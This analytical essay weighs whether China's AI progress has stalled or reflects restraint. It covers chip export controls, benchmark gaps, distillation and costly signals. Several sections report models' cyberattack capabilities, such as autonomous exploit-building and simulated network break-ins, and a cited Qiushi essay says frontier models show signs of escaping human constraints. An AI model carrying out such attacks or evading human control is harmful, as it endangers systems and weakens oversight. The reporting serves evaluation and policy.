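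Grunewald could therefore be roughly right about the total but wrong about how the chips arrived. The route matters for 2027 because refusing export licences does not directly stop smuggling. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. If each is worth even a tenth of an H100, the order would add more than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

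### Could Chinese models fall nine months behind?

A lasting shortage of chips should eventually slow the progress of Chinese models. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reported on 27 November that they might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed attributes the possible lag to export controls, still-maturing Chinese chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation.

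Each of the three pressures could plausibly slow a laboratory. Engineers who switch to Huawei's chips, for example, have to adapt software written for Nvidia's. The pressures would not last equally long, however. Chinese chips should improve with time, and the other two pressures depend on American officials and companies maintaining them.

Even a gap of the full nine months would not be a stall, since it is only two months longer than Epoch AI's average since 2023. The forecast supports a limited pause better than it supports the claim that China cannot build the feared system.

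### When the leader's own controls cause the stall

A chip shortage at Chinese companies does not by itself show that the threat has lapsed. A country that is short of chips because another country withholds them may be as eager to compete as ever, and the claim that it has stalled is true only while the export controls last.

Washington could end the stall most quickly by dropping the November rule on remote access. That could restore computing power almost at once, because the chips are already running abroad. SemiAnalysis expected one cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Southeast Asia to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That is more than three-quarters of what Grunewald expected China to acquire in the whole year.

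A few officials can make these decisions. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the November rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. His department does not seem eager to take credit for the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

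Trade talks also put pressure on the controls. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China has threatened countermeasures, and the two countries have until 10 January to extend their trade truce, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The controls could therefore be part of a bargain within weeks.

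Export controls may also speed up the domestic production that would make them useless. Suppose China could either buy 480,000 H200s a year while its own output grew by 50 percent a year, or buy none while its own output doubled every year. If it made 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, the controls would leave it with fewer new chips in each of the first three years and more from the fourth. Its cumulative total would be lower through the fourth year and higher from the fifth. With these invented growth rates, controls would help if the dangerous period came within about four years and backfire if it came later.

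Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued that the United States should not concede the Chinese market. But when Washington offered the H200, Beijing limited imports, which suggests that it would pursue self-sufficiency with or without controls. The controls may therefore speed up Chinese production less than they do in the example. However, three years of American restrictions had already given Beijing good reason not to depend on Nvidia, so its response in 2026 does not show what it would have done without those restrictions.

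### Buying time for safety

Controls can be useful even if they never produce a lasting stall. They could help secure the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, and American companies could use some of that time to test their systems and fix the problems they find.

Much of the objection about fragility does not apply to this argument. A government that wants a three-month pause has to keep its own controls in place for those three months, but it does not need to know what CXMT will produce in 2028. Even if it loosened the controls, newly licensed chips would take time to install and use. But China could use rented chips and any stockpile in Hong Kong much sooner.

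Chip controls do not make anyone use the time gained for safety work. If American companies keep going at full speed, a chip shortage in China widens their lead without making their systems any safer. Still, a politician who praises the controls for holding China back should find it harder to argue that the United States cannot delay for a safety test.

Congress could make the time that export controls provide more dependable by writing the controls into law. They would then be harder to trade away at a summit than controls that depend on the Commerce Secretary. According to ABC News, the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. ABC also reports that senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, have the Commerce Department track where chips go, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions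 on equipment.

### Supply indicators to watch

| Indicator | Would support a stall | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| American export rules | Congress writes the controls into law | Officials license large sales or relax the rules in a trade deal |
| Overseas data centres after 17 February | Large operators drop their Chinese customers | Operators receive licences, or split contracts to stay under the threshold |
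| Chinese import approvals | *None: Beijing can reverse a refusal* | Beijing admits H200s in bulk |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT's output stays low or its yield poor | Huawei receives Chinese-made memory in volume |
| Processor dies | SMIC's yield stops improving | Yield rises, or SMIC obtains better equipment |
| Use of Chinese chips | Laboratories still train their best models on Nvidia chips | A laboratory trains a frontier model entirely on Chinese ones |
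| Street price of Nvidia servers | Price rises while deliveries fall | Price falls while deliveries rise |

The street price is easy to misread on its own. It rises when chips become scarce, but also when Chinese companies bid against one another for a large new effort. A fall could mean that smugglers are bringing in more chips or that buyers have found Huawei's chips good enough, and either would count against a claim that the program has stalled.

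Memory deserves the most weight if Grunewald is right about the bottleneck, because Washington cannot stop CXMT's progress by refusing a licence for finished chips. Analysts should also ask how much foreign memory Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 ban. Huawei could keep up production for a while from old stock, then slow down when it ran out, even if its factories had improved.

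## Testing the rival's published models

If a shortage of chips is holding China back, its models should show the effect. Anyone can test a model once a company publishes it, so published models are the most open evidence about a rival's program. Testers usually express the result as a capability gap in months, but in the spring of 2026 estimates for one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranged from two months to eight.

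### Turning test scores into months

The eight-month figure came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Averaging the percentages would give a poor comparison, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and older models had taken different ones. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

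1/(1 + e<sup>δ − θ</sup>).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Because the fit accounts for task difficulty, models that took different tests can be compared on one scale, provided the tests overlap enough. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave the five domains equal weight.

CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

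To convert points into months, CAISI fitted a trend line to the scores of the best American models by release date and compared DeepSeek's score with it. The lag was about eight months, which matches the age of GPT-5, the OpenAI model that DeepSeek's most resembled. If the American frontier rose 460 points in those eight months, or about 57 a month, the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's score changes the lag by only about two weeks either way.

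The method's assumption that each model has a single level of ability is more questionable. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking gets one score in between, so the gap in months may be wrong for both skills.

### Why DeepSeek's own figure was two months

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were only about two months old. Much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's comes from V4 Pro's scores on six of CAISI's benchmarks.

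| Benchmark | Tasks | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | Public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44% | 78% |

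Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, more easily than they can with a private test. But the widest gap in the table is on a public test of hacking, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the public tests are also now too easy to separate good models, as the two scores of 96 percent show.

Outsiders cannot check private tests. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China, so a critic may suspect that it chose tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out a faulty set-up. In a later test of a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, described in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used the company's own prompt for mathematics. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

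These are good answers to the charge of rigging. They do not prove that CAISI chose the right tasks, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

The gap looked even smaller in public rankings. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks. Stanford University's AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on public leaderboards.

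A percentage lead like this is weak evidence of how far ahead the leader is in time, and its size depends on where the scale starts. On a chess-style rating scale, a leader with 1,500 points and a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points ahead and should win 56 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing any result.

### Kimi K3 and the month that followed

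The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the evaluator Arena had ranked it above the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. In Arena's broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

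A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The main benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code and scores how far it gets in turning each flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

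Kimi K3 was weakest at the final stage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading models reached step 28.5.

The joint test covered only hacking, so it did not contradict the reports about Kimi K3's coding. It was preliminary, and the model's overall cyber score was based on ExploitBench alone. Still, the test shows that a model can be close to the frontier in one field and far behind in another. A government worried about cyberattacks would have learned little from the website rankings.

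Both impressions were soon out of date. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but that newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, largely made up Kimi K3's deficit in hacking with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August, 22 days after the joint test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was holding back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

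Security researchers at Anthropic later compared GLM-5.3 with the company's own Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular, which has less stake in the result, also found GLM-5.3 capable of multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 attacks at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

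A model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Someone who fears a particular capability should test for it directly, as well as measuring how far the model is behind the frontier.

### Three months or six

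The newest estimates still disagree. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind on 3 December. It used another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparing models over time. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

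Britain's AISI had found a smaller gap in cybersecurity in the summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimated gap varies a lot across these results, even for one model.

| Model | Tasks | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | DeepSeek | 2 months |
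| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains, some tests private | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General index | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General, some tests private | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network break-in | AISI | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Barry | 6–7 months |
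| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Raschka | 3 months |

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the spread. AISI found a wider gap on long attacks than on short hacking problems, though it considers the evidence from long attacks weaker because it had fewer of them. Long tasks still matter because AI research is a long task, and none of the tests in the table directly measures whether a model can take over that research. The nearest substitute may be the length of task that a model can finish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind on that measure. SemiAnalysis argues that any fixed set of benchmarks can also mislead because each belongs to its own era.

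The measured gap depends on the date used. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was level with one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. It is also smaller if counted from when a model first becomes available. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, records that Moonshot was already selling access on 23 October, when the gap would have been 52 days.

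Spending limits can also change a result. Testers usually allow every model the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but token prices differ greatly between models. AISI estimates that one full-length attempt at the network break-in costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could try about 70 times with DeepSeek's model. Kimi K3 completed the same break-in once in ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Repetition helps less where a model has never succeeded. Kimi K3, for example, failed to run its own code on any ExploitBench target.

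Finally, many of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The two gaps are similar at present because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But if a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, these studies leave that model out and could make China look further behind than it is. Mixing the two comparisons can also create a false trend. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, while its average for Chinese models since 2023 was seven months. These figures cover different models and different years, so they don't show that China has nearly halved its lag.

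Results on hard tasks that developers could not have prepared for are the most useful for deciding whether a pause is safe. Based on those results, the gap in 2026 was probably closer to six months than three, though a cautious planner should still allow for three months.

### Models that nobody has published

Developers test their models privately before releasing them, and some models are never released. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. Nobody could have learned of this ability by testing the two companies' published models.

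A Chinese company could be in the same position. It would have even more reason to stay silent, because a government that can read other countries' secrets benefits from hiding that ability.

The effect on the measured gap depends on how long each side waits before publishing. Let *L* be the gap between published models, let *A* be the number of months that the leader keeps a new capability private, and let *B* be the same for the rival. The gap between what the two sides actually have is

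*L* + *A* − *B*.

Suppose *L* is three months. If American companies wait three months and Chinese ones wait one, the real gap is five months. If the Chinese companies wait six months instead, there is no gap.

Outsiders do not know *A* or *B*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within two weeks of putting the model on sale, and Z.ai promised a similar delay for GLM-5.3, so Chinese companies do not seem to wait long to publish models they have announced. They need customers, and strong new models attract them. But the announcement may come months after training ends, and a military laboratory does not need to attract customers. Published models are therefore good evidence of China's minimum capabilities but much weaker evidence of its maximum.

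### How much of the ability comes from copying

A rival's published models can also make it look more capable than it is on its own. Through distillation, a developer can train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers without working out how to produce them independently. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

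In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and others of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data.

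Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. That responds to the charge of wrongdoing but doesn't show how much China depends on it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The official has a reason to exaggerate its role, and the other two sources may have a reason to play it down. Nobody has published a measurement that would show how much it contributed.

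If copying explained most of China's progress, Chinese models should be weak at tasks that American models refuse to do. Kimi K3 fits this prediction. It scores poorly on hacking, and American companies block many hacking requests from the public. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the poor scores. GLM-5.3 fits less well, because it became good at hacking within weeks. However, Z.ai's engineers could have taught it that skill themselves or copied part of it, and the scores are consistent with either.

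Low scores can also have other causes, such as Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

A better test may come in 2027. If American companies manage to stop most distillation and it was the main source of Chinese progress, the gap should start to widen within a few months. Tighter chip controls could widen it too, but a slowdown that began soon after companies closed suspicious accounts, in Chinese laboratories that still had plenty of chips, would point to distillation.

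Whether a Chinese company distilled its model from a rival's matters a great deal to the claim that China might reach advanced AI first, because a company cannot copy a model that does not yet exist. It doesn't matter to concerns about what China might do with today's capabilities, since a copied model can be used to attack a power grid just as well as an original one.

### What a stall would look like

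Chinese models' scores would have to stop rising to show that China had stalled. A widening gap would not be enough, since the gap also widens when both countries advance and the United States advances faster. On CAISI's scale, when two scores each have a margin of error of 28 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 40. The best American models were recently gaining more than 40 points a month, but if the best Chinese model gained fewer than 40 in a year, testers could not distinguish its progress from none.

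Several conditions would have to hold before such a result deserved much weight:

- Testers use hard, private tasks that are close to the feared capability.
- They test every leading Chinese developer, including those that keep their weights closed.
- They allow enough tokens and repeated attempts that a cheap model can make full use of its price.
- The scores stay flat for about a year.

Apparent pauses in progress shorter than a year have already misled. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both solved 40 percent of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, and they solved 56 and 55 percent on SWE-Bench Verified. An observer could reasonably have wondered whether Chinese progress was levelling off. Less than five months later CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro had solved 74 percent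 on SWE-Bench Verified.

Even a year without progress could end with a single release from any laboratory in the country. Kimi K3's failures in July could not show what Z.ai was about to achieve. Counting chips would not have given much warning either. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. The base model is the product of the initial stage of training, which is usually the most expensive.

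An impressive launch alone should not overturn the claim that China's AI program has stalled. When Kimi K3 came out, independent testers showed within a week that its website-building skills did not extend to hacking. A government that had begun a pause could wait that long for results on the tasks it had named in advance. If the new model passed them, the claim of a stall would be false, even if distillation had supplied much of the model's ability. The government could still argue that China was unable to take the lead, but it would need evidence of what Chinese laboratories can discover on their own.

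## Judging whether the rival is choosing restraint

A Chinese model can do badly on a test because its developers could not make it better or because they chose not to, and only the second is restraint. Outsiders can count chips, but they have to infer choices from what Chinese leaders and companies say and do, and both may have reasons to mislead.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments find it hard to believe one another. Each knows its own intentions better than its rivals do, and often gains by misrepresenting them. Whether a government is racing or holding back, it would like its rival to slow down, so it has reason to praise caution. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk*, because the speaker loses nothing by making them, whether or not they are true. A *costly signal* is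 an action that a sincere government would be willing to take but an insincere one usually would not, because it would lose too much.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to make a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by spending something he will not get back, as when he mobilises troops, or tie his hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish him for breaking. Fearon was mainly interested in threats, but the same reasoning applies to reassurance. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was reassuring because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions.

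Expense alone does not make a signal informative. An AI safety summit costs a lot of money, but a racing government can host one as easily as a restrained one can. What matters is how much likelier the action is from a restrained government:

new odds of restraint = old odds × (chance of the action if restrained ÷ chance if racing).

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is holding back. If 90 percent of restrained governments would give a speech about AI safety and 80 percent of racing ones would too, hearing the speech raises the estimate to 22 percent. If 30 percent of restrained governments would open their data centres to inspectors but only 2 percent of racing ones would, seeing China do so raises the estimate from 20 to 79 percent. These percentages are invented, but no plausible choice would make the speech as strong a sign of restraint as the inspections.

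| Action | Cost to a restrained government | Extra cost to a racing one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or essay | None | None |
| Promise of a law | Almost none | Almost none |
| Delayed release | Lost sales | None, if its laboratories keep using the model |
| Dangerous skill removed before release | A weaker product | Little, if the developer keeps the full version |
| Enforced limit on training | Slower progress | Its chance of winning |
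| Data centres opened to inspectors | Some exposed secrets | Discovery |

A delayed release is especially ambiguous. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety work, but a company hiding its progress would also keep its best model private.

Leaders also find it harder to commit themselves credibly to restraint than to threats. A leader who backs down from a threat may look weak at home, but a Chinese leader who dropped a promise of caution to catch up with the United States would probably be popular. The punishment for breaking the promise would have to come from abroad, for example through an agreement that let the Americans resume work as soon as inspectors found a breach.

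### Is China racing?

ChinaTalk presented this argument in early 2025 as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a Skeptic. It found the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the Chinese government.

Chinese officials often talk about AI, but they usually mean its applications. In 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or just "general-purpose AI". An article in *People's Daily* a couple of months later explained the term in the second sense. When the industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI", the projects included data centres with only 1,024 chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes companies competing on efficiency, on winning users and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots, with encouragement from the state's AI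 Plus program. It adds that Chinese developers talk less about AGI than Americans do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent.

China also spends much less. In early 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan over five years, about $28 billion a year, for everything from chips to robotics. Alibaba planned to invest $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. According to Brookings, the four largest American cloud and internet companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

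Low spending is weak evidence of restraint, however, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. The idle chips that the Skeptic points to are better evidence. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small clusters, many of them underused, and a government in a hurry would have pooled them. This evidence may be out of date, though, because the price of Nvidia servers has tripled, and companies would seldom pay that much while plenty of usable equipment stood idle.

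The Believer's best evidence comes from companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI his company's "ultimate goal", and Alibaba planned to invest more in three years than it had in the previous ten. Local governments in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced AGI initiatives that pool chips and data, although the detailed plans focus mainly on ordinary uses such as health care and city management.

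Company leaders have since become bolder. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, "a very plain idea". These statements are more worrying than general talk of AGI because they concern AI that can take over AI research. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but don't yet take superintelligence seriously.

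People who think China is racing also argue that conduct should outweigh declared aims. Russian officials denied that Russia would invade Ukraine while its troops gathered at the border, and the buildup was a better guide to what Russia would do. China's conduct is mixed. Its companies keep releasing stronger models, and the state has put $47 billion into the latest round of its chip fund. But there is no public evidence that the state has concentrated the country's chips and researchers in one project, a step that ChinaTalk says would change its assessment. Most likely, several companies are racing with state support but no state-organised crash program.

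A government may forgo a crash program for reasons other than restraint, such as doubting that AGI is coming or expecting to copy the winner. Gwern's comment published on Obsolete cites the physicist Steve Hsu, who returned from meetings in China in 2024 describing a "quiet confidence" that the country could catch up a few years after anything important happened.

### Three readings of the newest evidence

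In the autumn of 2026, three developments seemed to point towards restraint. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival. China's planning agency promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A rival that signals restraint may be sincere, may be putting on a show, or may be behind and presenting that as a choice. These three explanations lead to different expectations about what will happen next.

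| Evidence | If the restraint is real | If it is for show | If it makes a virtue of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi* essay | Officials limit dangerous training, and companies obey | More warnings appear around summits, but no limits | The warnings fade as Chinese models catch up |
| AI law | Regulators use it to stop a leading company's project | It covers content and consumer products but exempts frontier research | Its limits lie beyond what Chinese companies can yet build |
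| Moonshot's cuts | They continue when an uncut model would lead the world | Outside tests find little reduction, or favoured customers get the full version | Moonshot abandons them once it could take the lead |

### The *Qiushi* essay

The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (*Qiushi*, 2026), appeared on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan. Its author writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers, jacquesthibs notes, take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

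Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on what they may say and think, so the essay may make it easier for them to propose limits. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen. This is weak evidence that the essay was not meant only for the summit.

The essay still commits no one to restraint in the AI race. Its author wants AI to stay under human control but also wants room for industry to experiment, and does not call for anyone to slow down. The essay attacks unilateral export controls and recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. A government that wanted to halt dangerous training would be unlikely to start with those. The lack of a call to slow down is also evidence against the cynical view that Beijing is using fear to hold back the leader, since such a campaign would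 presumably include a call for the leader to stop.

The essay gives outsiders some evidence of what people in the Party believe. The Skeptic's case in 2025 depended heavily on the claim that Chinese leaders did not expect AGI soon. If influential people in the Party now take an intelligence explosion seriously, they have a new reason to be careful and also a new reason to compete. So although the essay seems reassuring, it weakens one of the main arguments that China is not racing.

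Official language had been quite different two months earlier. In September, after a week of American warnings about extinction, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Even then, Chinese officials acknowledged some dangers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a system to control AI risks. A government safety framework published that month listed loss of control as a risk, according to 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*.

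### The promised law

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law and write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) points out that China still has no national law devoted to AI.

Beijing has made similar promises before. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke date the government's work on an AI law to mid-2023. In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation, and in July the planning agency promised a faster legislative process. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported that at the July briefing the agency's spokesman also promised more research on frontier models, including training methods and agents, and said he wanted the AI "horse" to run both fast and steadily. The promises so far are more consistent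 with a government that sincerely wants safe AI but also wants it quickly than with one choosing restraint.

An actual law could be a costly signal if it limited what companies may develop. China has shown that it will accept delay for the sake of political control. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to offer it to the public. But the licence governed public release, and Baidu could keep training better models while it waited. The strength of the signal would therefore depend on whether the law restricted training as well as release, and whether state and military laboratories had to obey it. Even a strict law would constrain the government only weakly, because the Party can change it or decline to enforce it.

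### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot's decision is the strongest of the three signals, because the company measured what it gave up. As training continued, the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it to. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this skill to security material in two stages of training and removed the material from both. Moonshot then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, allowing three attempts at each.

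Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results.

| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. They also put Moonshot behind DeepSeek's open model, which it had been ahead of. A company that cared only about rankings would have avoided that. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, and an attacker who wanted the missing skill could use DeepSeek's model instead.

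The commercial cost seems to have been low. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so most programmers would have had little reason to switch. Nobody has published an estimate of lost sales.

Moonshot had other reasons to make the cuts. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Publishing a model's weights makes them available abroad, so Moonshot may have been preparing for these rules. The White House had also accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave it a reason to look responsible. The draft rules are poor evidence of restraint by the state, since an export ban on hacking tools doesn't stop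 China from building them.

Moonshot's stated principle is that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says the released model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot gives up little by following this principle while it trails, but could give up a great deal if it led. The decisive test will come when a Moonshot model would be the best in the world at hacking if released without reducing its cyber capability.

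More importantly, Moonshot limited what it published, not what it could build. The 90.5 percent score came from a version the company trained without the cuts. Outsiders can now test the public weights, but they cannot tell whether Moonshot deleted the stronger version, kept it or gave it to the government. The episode is good evidence that at least one Chinese developer will accept a small loss to reduce misuse. Moonshot's behaviour has changed since the summer, when British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. But the cuts show almost nothing about whether China is holding back from developing AI that can take over AI research.

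### Companies and the state

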